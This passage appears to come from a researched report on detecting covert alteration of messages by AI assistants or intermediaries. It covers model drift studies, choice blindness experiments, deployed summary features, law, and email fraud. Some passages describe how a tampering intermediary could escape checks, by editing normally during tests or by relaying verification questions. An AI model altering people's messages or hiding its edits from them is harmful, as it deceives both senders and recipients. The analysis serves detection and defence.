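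The experiment may exaggerate how much a model changes Ana's meaning when she clicks a button to correct her commas. The models saw the expert's feedback along with the instruction, and some of that feedback concerned claims and evidence. A model could therefore be told to fix the grammar while also seeing a request for a stronger argument. But this can't fully explain the changes, because the models altered the essays' emotional language even more when the researchers left the feedback out.

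In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Heavy users said their essays sounded less like them but were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else, which suggests that people who notice a change may not object to it.

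The researchers also compared a human peer review with an AI-written one for each of about 9,000 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference. According to the abstract, the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in the body are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3. The comparison provides little evidence about editing anyway, because nobody knows what the reviewers would have written without AI.

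### The same measurement, read two ways

Personal stories resemble private messages more than essays do. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 such stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking. The instructions were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply to rewrite it. No instruction was limited to correcting grammar, so the study can't confirm the finding about grammar edits.

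Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style and found that, when simply asked to improve a text, all three models shifted each one in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53%. The rewrites also contained fewer words like "because" and more abstract nouns. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the effects by 32%. In one story, however, this instruction led Claude to invent an "almost instinctive need" to see other people doing well, where the author had written that they loved to keep people happy.

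Such edits would make a check based on Ana's writing style much less reliable. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style alone, choosing from all 300 originals. The match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. If Ana normally has an assistant polish her mail, Ben has little of her own style to compare a suspicious message with.

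The two studies seem to disagree about meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change what a text means, whereas van Nuenen concludes that they mostly change its form. Both rely partly on the same small program for comparing the meaning of texts, but they judge its results against different baselines. Van Nuenen found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between original and rewritten stories and only 0.22 between unrelated ones, so the rewrites look faithful. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' changes with the changes writers made to their own essays, and the models' changes look large by that standard.

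Both readings are reasonable, but neither settles the question for a message like Ana's. A high similarity score mainly shows that two texts are about the same things, as "I can do Thursday" and "I can't do Thursday" are. A filter that accepted every edit scoring above 0.84 might therefore accept one that changed "can" to "can't".

The four designs differ in other ways:

| Study | What the model received | What it had to do | How the researchers judged the result |
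|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Short posts and arguments | Improve or draft a post, keeping voice and meaning | Classifiers scored stance before and after |
| Liu and colleagues | A proposition and a stance, but no message | Write an argument | The same model read the stance back |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Student essays, mostly with feedback | Revise them, in one condition for grammar only | Comparison with the authors' own revisions |
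| van Nuenen | Personal stories | Improve or rewrite them | Measures of style before and after |

Despite these differences, all four studies found that the changes don't cancel out. Models from different companies tend to err in the same direction, and instructions to keep a text faithful didn't fully work. The direction depends on the task, however. GPT-5.4 turned mild agreement into strong agreement when it wrote arguments, whereas people who relied heavily on a model for essays more often ended up neutral. So Ana and Ben have no general figure for honest drift that they could subtract. None of the studies used private messages between people who know each other, and an essay gives a model far more room to change the meaning than a one-line message does.

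### Telling tampering from ordinary editing

If Ana and Ben have her original sentence, they could measure their own assistant's drift by running the sentence through it 200 times and counting how often "finally" appears. If it never does, ordinary editing probably adds the word less than 1.5% of the time, and they have good reason to suspect another cause. The test works only with the same model and instructions, and the provider may have updated either since March. An intermediary that controls the assistant could also make it edit normally during the test.

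A pattern of small shifts takes more work to find. Suppose the honest assistant raises the stance score of a message by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and an intermediary adds another 0.05. To have a 90% chance of detecting the extra shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Ana and Ben would need to compare both copies of about 77 messages. That is feasible if their archive is intact, but the calculation assumes they know the honest assistant's average shift exactly. If that average could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.10 for their kind of message, they couldn't tell whether anyone had interfered, even with thousands of comparisons.

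## Experiments on whether people notice changed words

Ana and Ben will compare copies only if something strikes one of them as odd. Ana normally never sees the version Ben received, and Ben, who does see it, doesn't know what she meant. Ana can notice the change only if she sees her altered words, for example because Ben quotes them and the intermediary fails to restore the original, or because it has also edited her sent folder. Psychologists have tested something similar by secretly changing what people have just said or written and presenting the altered version to them as their own.

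### Hearing yourself say another word

*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people said one word and heard themselves say another. The 78 Swedish speakers took a Stroop test, in which they saw the name of one colour printed in another and had to name the colour of the print. Sound-isolating headsets played their own voices back to them. The experimenters recorded each participant saying "grey". Later, when the same person correctly said "green", the experimenters blocked the live sound and played the recording. They also made the opposite swap, and each participant got four swaps in a test of 250 items. After each swap, the question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen.

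When the timing was nearly perfect, participants detected 32% of the swaps, and no more than 4% with certainty. When the timing was slightly off, they detected 55.5%. In 85% of the undetected cases, they believed they had said the word they heard. Some gave that word as their answer, and others corrected a mistake they hadn't made.

*Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* objects that participants detected about 73% of the swaps by another count, and that the Stroop test may have used up attention they needed for listening. Lind and colleagues excluded the 129 swaps that came after a participant's first detection, because by then the participant knew what to listen for. This probably explains much of the difference between the counts. If participants detected all of those swaps, the overall rate would be between 60% and 74%. Lind and colleagues' lower rate is the better guide to how often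 people who suspect nothing notice a swap, while the higher rate shows how quickly the trick stops working once someone has noticed one.

The test conditions also made the changed words harder to notice. Only two answers made sense for each item, "green" and "grey" sound alike in Swedish, and participants weren't choosing their own words, because the colour of the print determined the right answer. Lind and colleagues expect people to reject a word that makes no sense in context, and say they don't know how far the result applies to everyday speech.

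### Answers that changed on the page

Written answers are closer to Ana's case. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice presented as your own isn't the one you made. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned the page, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements beside the unchanged ratings. Someone who had fully agreed that governments should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now seemed to have fully agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

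Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, mostly on the spot. When they missed one, they often argued coherently for the view they had rejected minutes earlier. They noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of those involving ratings at the ends of the scale.

The study's best-known figure, that 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, makes Ana's position sound worse than it is. The published totals imply that about 110 people accepted a total of 143 reversals, so only about 33 accepted two. At least 70% of those who faced two usable reversals must therefore have caught one or both. If an intermediary keeps showing Ana altered versions of her own words, she will probably notice one fairly soon.

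But people who noticed a reversal hardly ever guessed that the questionnaire had changed. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Ana might react the same way to a quote that sounds harsher than she remembers, and assume she wrote it in a hurry.

Other researchers have repeated the basic experiment with different material:

- In Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with statements about it. The experimenters secretly changed three of each person's answers, then discussed the answers with them. Although participants corrected most of the changes, 72% of them missed at least one.
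- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered three ratings for each of 88 people. Most participants could still recall their original rating, so forgetting doesn't fully explain why they accepted the new one.
- *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments on political surveys, one on paper and one with a less magical procedure.
- Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and explain their choice. In 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected.

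| Study | What changed | Share of changes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Which of two unfamiliar texts a person had preferred | 9% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | Political survey answers | 12% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | Political survey answers | 41% |
| *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* | Ratings of sympathy | 40.5% |
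| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements | 47% |
| Stille and colleagues | Statements about a filmed crime | 61% |

Detection rates vary too widely to give Ana a single figure. People did worst with texts they hadn't written and had no particular reason to care about. They did best when they had just watched the events in question. Stille and colleagues also cite a study in which people missed only about 10% of the changes made to their answers about their own past misconduct. Ana's messages to Ben concern her own plans and a colleague she knows, so she should do better than Wu's participants.

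The difference in detection rates between the two American experiments may come from how likely participants thought a change was. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people trusted the paper survey because writing on paper doesn't normally change, whereas people are used to computers malfunctioning. If that explanation is right, people who know their mail assistant sometimes changes words will catch more changes than people who expect email to arrive as it was written.

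People who don't report a change may still partly notice it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that participants in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't report anything wrong. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but nine people who later described the manipulation had let every swap pass at the time. If Ana has a vague feeling that something is wrong but never mentions it to Ben, the feeling doesn't help her much.

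### When the record changes the memory

An edited sent folder could change what the sender remembers as well as hide the alteration. In Stille and colleagues' experiment, most of the participants who missed changes later remembered the film in line with the altered answers, while only a small minority of the control group did. *Memory blindness* reports the same pattern for people who watched slideshows of crimes and then saw doctored versions of their own accounts.

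The effect can last. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which researchers raised people's own ratings of psychological symptoms such as poor concentration. More than 60% of the participants missed the change, and a week later those people rated the same symptoms higher than others. Ana might similarly come to remember being annoyed with Ben. But Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions after altering people's political answers, although an earlier Swedish study had found one.

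### Remembering the gist

If Ana has no record she can trust, she has to rely on her memory of what she wrote. Jacqueline Sachs tested this kind of memory in 1967 by having people listen to short passages, then judge whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. Right after hearing the original, they noticed changes in both wording and meaning. After another 80 syllables, roughly half a minute, they still noticed most changes in meaning but were close to guessing when only the form had changed.

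On this evidence, Ana would probably accept "I need the figures first" as "First I need the figures", but not as "I don't need the figures". Adding "finally" falls somewhere between these, because it changes the attitude but not the facts. Janice Keenan, Brian MacWhinney and Deborah Mayhew found in 1977 that people who had taken part in a lunchtime discussion remembered the exact wording of personally charged remarks, such as jokes or insults, much better than that of neutral ones. Ana would then have a good chance of remembering a jibe she had made, but it is less clear whether she would be equally sure that she hadn't made one.

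Writing with AI makes Ana's memory of what she wrote less reliable. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) is about people misremembering what they created with AI and what they created without it. It notes that people find it harder to recall the source of a text when their own material and someone else's are very similar. An assistant that imitates Ana's style would produce that similarity.

People may also approve of a changed version of their message when they see it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited only about 23% of the paragraphs an AI had written for them, and preferred the AI's text to their own in about 58% of cases. Warnings about effects the AI might have, such as making their political opinions look more extreme, didn't reliably change either figure. These writers knew an AI was involved and could change the text, so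 the study didn't test secret alteration.

### Odd words from a real person

Ben didn't write the message, so he can't check it against his memory. He can only judge whether it sounds like Ana and, if it doesn't, try to explain why. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) tested how people explain words that don't fit the person saying them. They used "echoborgs", people who repeat whatever a chatbot tells them through a hidden earpiece.

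In the most relevant of the three experiments, 41 participants thought they were having a ten-minute conversation with another volunteer. Twenty of them sat opposite a 23-year-old woman who spoke a chatbot's words. The other 21 spoke aloud and read the chatbot's replies on a screen. The chatbots were Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, which often lost track of a conversation and would seem much less capable than a current language model.

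Fourteen of the people who read the replies on a screen said afterwards that they thought they had been talking to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the woman. Those who met her still found the conversation strange. They rated their comfort at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for the people at the screen, and 15 of them suspected that she was acting or following a script. Asked what the study was about, some guessed that it concerned shy people, or people with autism or a speech impairment.

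So people noticed that something was wrong but attributed it to something about her. In a related experiment, Corti and Gillespie told participants that the other party was either a real chatbot or a person pretending to be one. Of the 28 participants who met a human speaker, 22 chose "a person pretending", compared with 11 of the 30 who read text.

Ben's position is worse than the participants' in one respect, because Ana really did write nearly everything he reads. But he reads text instead of talking to her in person, and in these experiments text made people more likely to suspect a machine. A known name and address may reduce suspicion somewhat, as the woman's body did. Corti and Gillespie didn't test that, since their participants were all talking to strangers.

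### Why Ben blames Ana's mood

People often misread the tone of an email even when nobody has altered it. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues had students send each other serious and sarcastic statements about everyday subjects, either by email or as voice recordings. Senders expected their partners to identify the tone about 78% of the time, whether by email or by voice. Listeners identified it correctly 73% of the time, but email readers did so only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The email readers thought they had been right about 90% of the time.

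Ben would therefore probably feel sure that he has read "finally" correctly. The word really is a reproach, and his only mistake would be thinking that Ana wrote it. Ana would be just as confident that her original sentence sounded friendly. Since both know that people misread emails, they could easily explain the disagreement as an innocent misreading.

It is also reasonable for Ben to blame a curt message on Ana's mood. Suppose one in 50 of Ana's own messages is curt, while an intermediary trying to cause trouble would make one in five curt. A curt message is then ten times as likely if there is an intermediary. If Ben initially puts the chance that somebody is altering his mail at 1 in 10,000, the message should raise it only to about 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever bad moods are common and tampering is rare.

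Three curt messages in a row would raise his suspicion to about 9% if they were independent, but they aren't, because one bad week for Ana could explain three curt messages as easily as one. He may also suspect that she has started writing with AI, but he would still hold her responsible for what it wrote.

### A chat in which nobody receives the other's words

Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues built a chat system that does not deliver messages (*Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, 2025). Each person talks to an AI agent that plays the other person. If Alice writes that she went to the cinema yesterday, her agent passes that fact to Bob's agent, which mentions it to Bob in its own words when it fits into their conversation. Bob's news reaches Alice the same way.

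The designer decides what the agents keep and what they change. For two people who quarrel about politics, the agents would drop the emotional outbursts and present each side's arguments with understanding. To make a conversation livelier, they would remove information about how strongly people feel and express everything very enthusiastically. Aoyama and colleagues call these changes "modulation" rather than errors because they are deliberate.

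Their prototype uses GPT-4o and is meant to help strangers get along. It sends replies sentence by sentence, with a delay of 2.5 seconds per Japanese character, because a pilot study suggested that this would seem more natural. When an agent lacks the information to answer a question about the person it is playing, it answers evasively.

The paper presents a design and a prototype but reports no experiment on what users knew, felt or noticed. It leaves such studies, and the question of how to show users what the agents have changed, to future work. It is therefore not evidence that two people would be fooled or would enjoy the conversation.

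Its account of feedback is still useful. In normal conversation, a speaker learns from a listener's puzzled reply that something has gone wrong. In this system, the reply goes first to the agent, which can answer at once. If Ben asked "Are you annoyed with me?", the agent playing Ana could reassure him or confirm it before Ana knew he had asked.

Researchers have tested covert changes to both sides of a conversation, but in video instead of text. Pablo Arias-Sarah and others, including two of the choice-blindness researchers, altered people's facial expressions in video calls without telling them, in work cited by Aoyama and colleagues. They found that aligning the smiles of people on a date made them more attracted to each other. A changed smile leaves no words to quote or compare, so it is probably easier to hide than a changed message.

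### How people catch mistakes

People often ask each other what they meant, which researchers call conversational repair. In 2015, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues studied informal conversation in 12 languages and found that people asked for clarification about once every 1.4 minutes on average. People could recognise old chatbots partly because the chatbots couldn't notice and correct misunderstandings. But people mostly ask for clarification when they haven't heard or understood something. Ben understands "if you finally send the figures", so he has little reason to ask what it means.

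Ben could instead ask something only Ana would know, such as what they ate at Carla's leaving party. This works against an impersonator who has to invent the answer, but not against an intermediary that alters real messages, because it can pass the question to Ana and return her correct answer untouched. Ben would then be more confident that he was reading Ana's own words.

Private knowledge is more useful when it comes up by accident. If Ana handed Ben half the figures in the corridor, a message asking for all of them would make no sense to him, and the intermediary could not have learned about the handover from the mailbox. Participants in the choice-blindness studies rarely had such knowledge to help them. Hall and colleagues found, however, that politically active people were more likely to catch reversed statements on current issues than reversed abstract principles, which suggests that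 detailed involvement in a subject can help.

### What a long relationship changes

Corti and Gillespie's participants knew each other for ten minutes, and nobody in the survey experiments faced later consequences from the altered answer. Ana and Ben have years of earlier messages to compare with, and each will see whether the other's behaviour matches the words. If Ana is cheerful at lunch on the day she supposedly wrote three cold emails, Ben has evidence that no participant in these studies had. Ana and Ben also have more at stake, which gives them a reason to talk about the mismatch.

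Higher stakes alone may not make people notice more. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents noticed 11% of swaps at the time if the choice mattered more to them and 9.5% if it mattered less. Adults who work together may be different, but these experiments didn't test that.

The experiments also made changes easier to notice than they would be in real correspondence. Participants usually saw a changed answer within minutes of giving the original, and the experimenter asked them directly to explain it. Many reported a problem only in the interview afterwards, when asked whether anything had seemed strange. Ana may see a quote from her own message weeks later, in the middle of other work, and no one will ask her that question.

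Someone who knows the sender well can also find more ways to excuse a cold message than a stranger can. Ben knows that Ana's mother is ill, that she dislikes Thursdays and that he was late with the figures in March. Any of these would explain "finally" without an intermediary having changed the message.

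## Deployed products that change what the recipient receives

Large mail, messaging and video companies already change what people receive from each other. They usually add a summary and occasionally replace the original, so a recipient can read something the sender never wrote even when the intermediary isn't hostile. The products differ in who turns the change on, who finds out about it and whether the recipient can still get the original.

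| Product | What changes | Who turns it on | Who can tell | Where the original is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail summaries | A summary appears above an email thread | Google, except in regions where the reader has to | The reader | Below the summary |
| WhatsApp summaries | A summary stands in for unread messages | The reader | Only the reader | In the chat |
| Apple's message summaries | A summary replaces the latest message in the list of chats | The reader, by turning on Apple Intelligence | The reader | Inside the chat |
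| LinkedIn's "enhance your post", until July 2026 | The wording of a post before publication | The author | The author | In the author's draft, if she kept it |
| YouTube's enhancement, summer 2025 | The look of some short videos | YouTube | Nobody, until people noticed | In the creator's own files |
| YouTube's enhancement under its later rules | Picture, resolution and sound | YouTube, unless the creator opts out | Anyone who checks the settings | In YouTube's files; viewers can choose the original resolution |

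### Summaries that nobody asked for

In 2025, Gmail's phone app began showing summaries automatically above longer English-language threads and updating them as replies arrived (Google, *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app*). Users previously had to tap a button to get a summary. Readers can collapse a summary, but to hide them all they have to turn off Gmail's "smart features", which also removes other AI tools, according to Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. Smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan.

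On phones, the overview can also find a task and deadline in an email and offer to remind the reader. Suppose it turned Ana's "I can do Thursday, but I need the figures first" into "Send figures by Thursday". Ben would read her condition as an instruction. Google warns that its AI features may be inaccurate and asks readers to report mistakes, but Ben can recognise a mistake only if he reads the email.

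WhatsApp leaves summaries off until a user turns them on. The company promises in *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) that nobody else in the chat can see that someone used one. This protects Ben's privacy, but when he answers strangely, Ana can't tell whether he misread her message or never opened it. People who don't want anyone to summarise a particular chat with AI can use the Advanced Chat Privacy setting, which applies to everyone in the chat, according to heise online's *Meta is working on chat summaries and more privacy protection for WhatsApp*.

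Message summaries turn on automatically with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Apple tells users to turn them off if they would rather see the most recent message in each conversation. While they are on, someone who only glances at the list of chats sees the software's wording instead of the sender's.

### Apple's false headlines

Summaries can be wrong even when no attacker has distorted them with hidden instructions. In December 2024 iPhone users received an Apple notification that Luigi Mangione, who was in prison on a murder charge, had shot himself. It attributed this to BBC News, which had not reported it. The BBC complained to Apple, and Reporters Without Borders urged the company to disable the summary feature (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote on his blog that Ken Schwencke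 had caught the feature condensing a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested".

Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning about errors to the settings. When Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26, the option carried a red warning that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines". AppleInsider notes that only the news category had such a warning, although users could also choose summaries for communication apps. According to 9to5Mac, news summaries also carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", while summaries in other categories were marked only by italics.

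A summary of Ana's message can change its meaning just as a summary of a headline can, and italics won't warn a reader who doesn't know what they stand for. Apple still had some reason to treat news differently, because a false headline reaches many people and Ben can open Ana's message with one tap. The BBC also had advantages that Ana lacks, since its headline was public, its readers could send it screenshots of the false version, and Apple had to worry about a complaint from a well-known broadcaster.

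A distortion that shows up only across many summaries is harder to complain about. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), Apple's model summarised 200 generated news stories. It mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, but in over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. A reader who compared one of these summaries with its story would probably find nothing wrong.

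### A writing tool that LinkedIn withdrew

LinkedIn's "enhance your post" rewrote a post at its author's request. She could read the new version before publishing it, but her audience received only the version she published. LinkedIn removed the tool in July 2026, after more than two years of use. According to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), its replacement proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. That claim should be tested, because language models asked to correct only grammar have sometimes changed a writer's conclusion.

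The company made the change while trying to reduce low-quality AI-written posts. It also gave readers a button to report a post that "seems like AI slop", and said authors would learn from the reports when they sounded inauthentic. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which Pangram, a maker of AI-detection software, flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. If those figures are even roughly right, a post that doesn't sound like its author is weak evidence that anyone has interfered with it, because the author may have had AI write it.

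### How creators caught YouTube

In the summer of 2025, YouTube altered some Shorts, its short videos, after creators had uploaded them, without telling the creators or the viewers. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts* (2025), people had noticed since June that faces and hair in some clips looked too clean to be real. On 27 June a Reddit user posted screenshots of one video at different resolutions and argued that AI was adding and removing details.

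The screenshots alone were inconclusive because YouTube always makes compressed copies of an upload at several resolutions, which also changes fine detail. Comparing hashes would have been useless for the same reason.

Creators had better evidence because they knew what they had made. An artist called Mr. Bravo runs his videos through an old video recorder to give them a grainy 1980s look. The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025) reports his complaint that the published versions were "completely different to what was originally uploaded". His case was unusually clear because software designed to remove noise had removed the grain he had deliberately added.

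Rhett Shull, a musician with about 750,000 subscribers, posted the same video on YouTube and Instagram. He then published a comparison in which the YouTube version looked smoother and gave his face what he called an oil-painting effect. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users' Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reports that the comparison video had more than 600,000 views. Instagram provided a second channel outside YouTube's control, but it processes video too, so the comparison showed that the two versions differed but couldn't by itself show which company was responsible. The creator's own file is a better reference for determining that.

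YouTube confirmed the changes in August, about two months after the Reddit post. Rene Ritchie, who handles its relations with creators, described an experiment that used "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise and make videos clearer. Android Authority reports that the confirmation came after the technology channel TechLinked made a video that drew attention to Shull's. It also reports that creators could not turn the changes off. Creators could detect the alteration because they had the originals, but they got an explanation only after the issue drew public attention.

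People disagreed about whether YouTube's enhancements counted as AI. YouTube's spokeswoman said that they did not use generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that machine learning is a branch of AI and suspected that YouTube had chosen the term "machine learning" to avoid concern. The Atlantic noted that image generators also work by refining a noisy picture into a clear one, which might explain why the results resembled AI-generated images. The choice of term doesn't affect whether viewers saw a video as its creator made it.

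Shull worried that his audience would blame him, because viewers might think he was making his videos with AI, using deepfakes or cutting corners. Ana could likewise be blamed for the word "finally", but she can't open Ben's inbox to see what he received, whereas Shull could watch his own video on YouTube much as a viewer would. He also had a large audience to help him get an answer.

YouTube's changes are only partly comparable to altering private messages. They affected how videos looked, not what anyone in them said, and the reports don't suggest that YouTube wanted to mislead viewers about the content. The Atlantic couldn't determine whether every viewer received the altered versions.

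YouTube later disclosed more. *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* announced that AI would raise the resolution of some uploads, and promised to keep the original files, let creators opt out and label the enhanced version in viewers' settings. YouTube may still apply changes automatically, including to brightness, colour and sound, according to its *Video & audio quality enhancements*. A creator who objects must find two checkboxes in the advanced settings on a computer, and her choice doesn't affect videos already uploaded. This disclosure is much better than silence, but a creator who never opens those settings may know no more than she did in 2025.

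### Edits and deletions without AI

An operator can make people appear to have written things they didn't, even without a language model. In November 2016 Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, edited comments in which members of a pro-Trump forum had insulted him by username. For about an hour, he replaced his username with those of the forum's moderators, so the members seemed to be insulting their own moderators. The comments didn't carry the mark that Reddit normally adds after an edit. Members noticed the changed names, and Huffman admitted making the edits.

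Reddit users could catch Huffman's edits because the comments were public and the commenters remembered whom they had insulted. But they had no sent folder to check. Reddit held the main copy of each comment, so changing it changed what everyone saw, including the person who wrote it. If Huffman had changed a less memorable word in an older comment, the commenter would probably have had only memory or a screenshot to check it against.

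WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, went further by blocking entire private messages. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent messages containing sensitive terms between accounts it controlled and checked which arrived. Some accounts were registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers and others with foreign ones. A message with a blocked term never appeared on the recipient's screen, and WeChat notified neither person. The filter applied to accounts first registered with a mainland number, even if the owner later switched to a foreign one. It blocked more terms in group chats than in one-to-one chats.

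This design avoids the main difficulty that Ana and Ben face, because one team holds both copies and can compare them without using the channel it is testing. It works well against a filter that applies the same rules to everyone's messages. It would work badly against an intermediary that bases its edits on information about two particular people, because test accounts have no real relationship for it to damage. Researchers could give their accounts a long and believable history, but they would have to guess what might trigger an edit.

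### What European law covers

The European rule that applies most directly to private messages is Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive (2002), which is older than any of these products. It requires EU countries to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or surveilling communications, unless the users concerned consent or a law authorises it. Since December 2020 the rule has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. It protects confidentiality and doesn't mention altering a message. But software has to read a message before it can reword it, so a provider that secretly rewrote a user's email would almost certainly break the rule.

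Consent makes the position less clear. Ben can agree to let an assistant summarise his mail, but the mail contains Ana's words, so "the users concerned" could mean both of them. A provider may also argue that people consented by accepting its terms. That argument is stronger for a summary Ben can see than for a change nobody told him about.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably cover an AI system that swapped the account number in an invoice. Adding "finally" to Ana's message is also deceptive, but it is doubtful whether a bad week between two colleagues counts as significant harm. If a long series of such changes led to one of them losing their job, the ban would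 be easier to apply.

The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. They cover text less fully than images and sound. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake image, recording or video has to disclose it, whereas AI-written text needs disclosure only if it is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, disclosure isn't required if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty doesn't cover private emails.

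Companies that supply AI systems have a separate duty to mark generated or manipulated content, including text, so that software can detect it. But the Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the meaning of what the user put in. A supplier could claim this exemption for a one-adverb change, though Ben might consider the change substantial. A one-line message also has very little room for a hidden mark.

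Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law leaves biased editing largely unregulated. The AI Act requires companies with the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a bias in users' texts would qualify. They also note that the Act treats systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections, which a writing assistant is not, even if it shifts people's votes. A revision of the Act has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

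The paper's reading of systemic risk is open to dispute because the Act's preamble lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among the examples, as the paper mentions in a footnote. The paper is also about bias that nobody necessarily intended. A company that altered messages on purpose would have more trouble explaining why the manipulation ban didn't apply.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to examine systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. This access could help outsiders discover alterations that no single user can see. But these duties apply to platforms that publish to an audience, so they fit YouTube or LinkedIn better than private email. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that regulators will enforce them, and cite a report that platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary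 commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access. The University of Sydney's *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* says YouTube's undisclosed edits were likely within the platform's legal rights.

### What US law covers

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits deliberately capturing the contents of other people's communications with a device. It allows this if one party has consented, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If Ben turns on an assistant that summarises his mail, his consent is normally enough under federal law, although California and some other states can require everyone's. If nobody consented, as in the full scenario, the prohibition clearly applies to an outsider who captures Ana's message on its way and rewrites it.

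A provider has more grounds for a defense, because the Act excludes equipment that the provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. Judges have disagreed about how broadly this exclusion applies. In 2013 Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, read it narrowly and allowed a lawsuit over the scanning of Gmail messages for advertising to continue. Later that year Paul Grewal, a judge in the same district, read it broadly in another case about Google's use of personal data. A mail company might persuade a court that correcting or condensing messages is part of its ordinary business, but it would have a much harder time defending the secret insertion of reproaches that way.

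The Stored Communications Act makes it an offence to get into a mail system without authorisation and obtain or alter a stored message, or prevent the user from reaching it. However, it exempts conduct authorised by the company that provides the service. A hacker who edits Ana's sent folder therefore breaks this law, but her mail company doesn't if it makes the same edit. The company might still face claims for fraud, breach of contract or deceptive business practices, depending on what it promised her and why it changed the message.

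Under US law, a company's liability for an edit can also depend on how much the edit changes the meaning. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users write. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court explained that a website keeps this protection if it corrects a user's spelling or trims a post for length. It loses the protection if it deletes "not" from a sentence saying that somebody did not steal an artwork, and so makes the sentence libellous. "Finally" would be unlikely to expose a company to a libel claim, because telling Ben that he is late with some figures isn't libel, even if Ana didn't write that.

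## Criminal cases in which messages were altered

In 2019 a thief stole $1 million by getting between an Israeli startup and the Chinese firm that had agreed to invest in it. The two companies thought they were emailing each other, but both were writing to the thief, who read each message, changed it if necessary and passed it on. Ben David (2019), in *Incident Response Casefile*, describes how his team at the security company Check Point investigated the theft. The thief did to these companies much of what the intermediary does to Ana and Ben, though Ben David reports no evidence that a language model was used.

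### Thirty-two emails and a cancelled meeting

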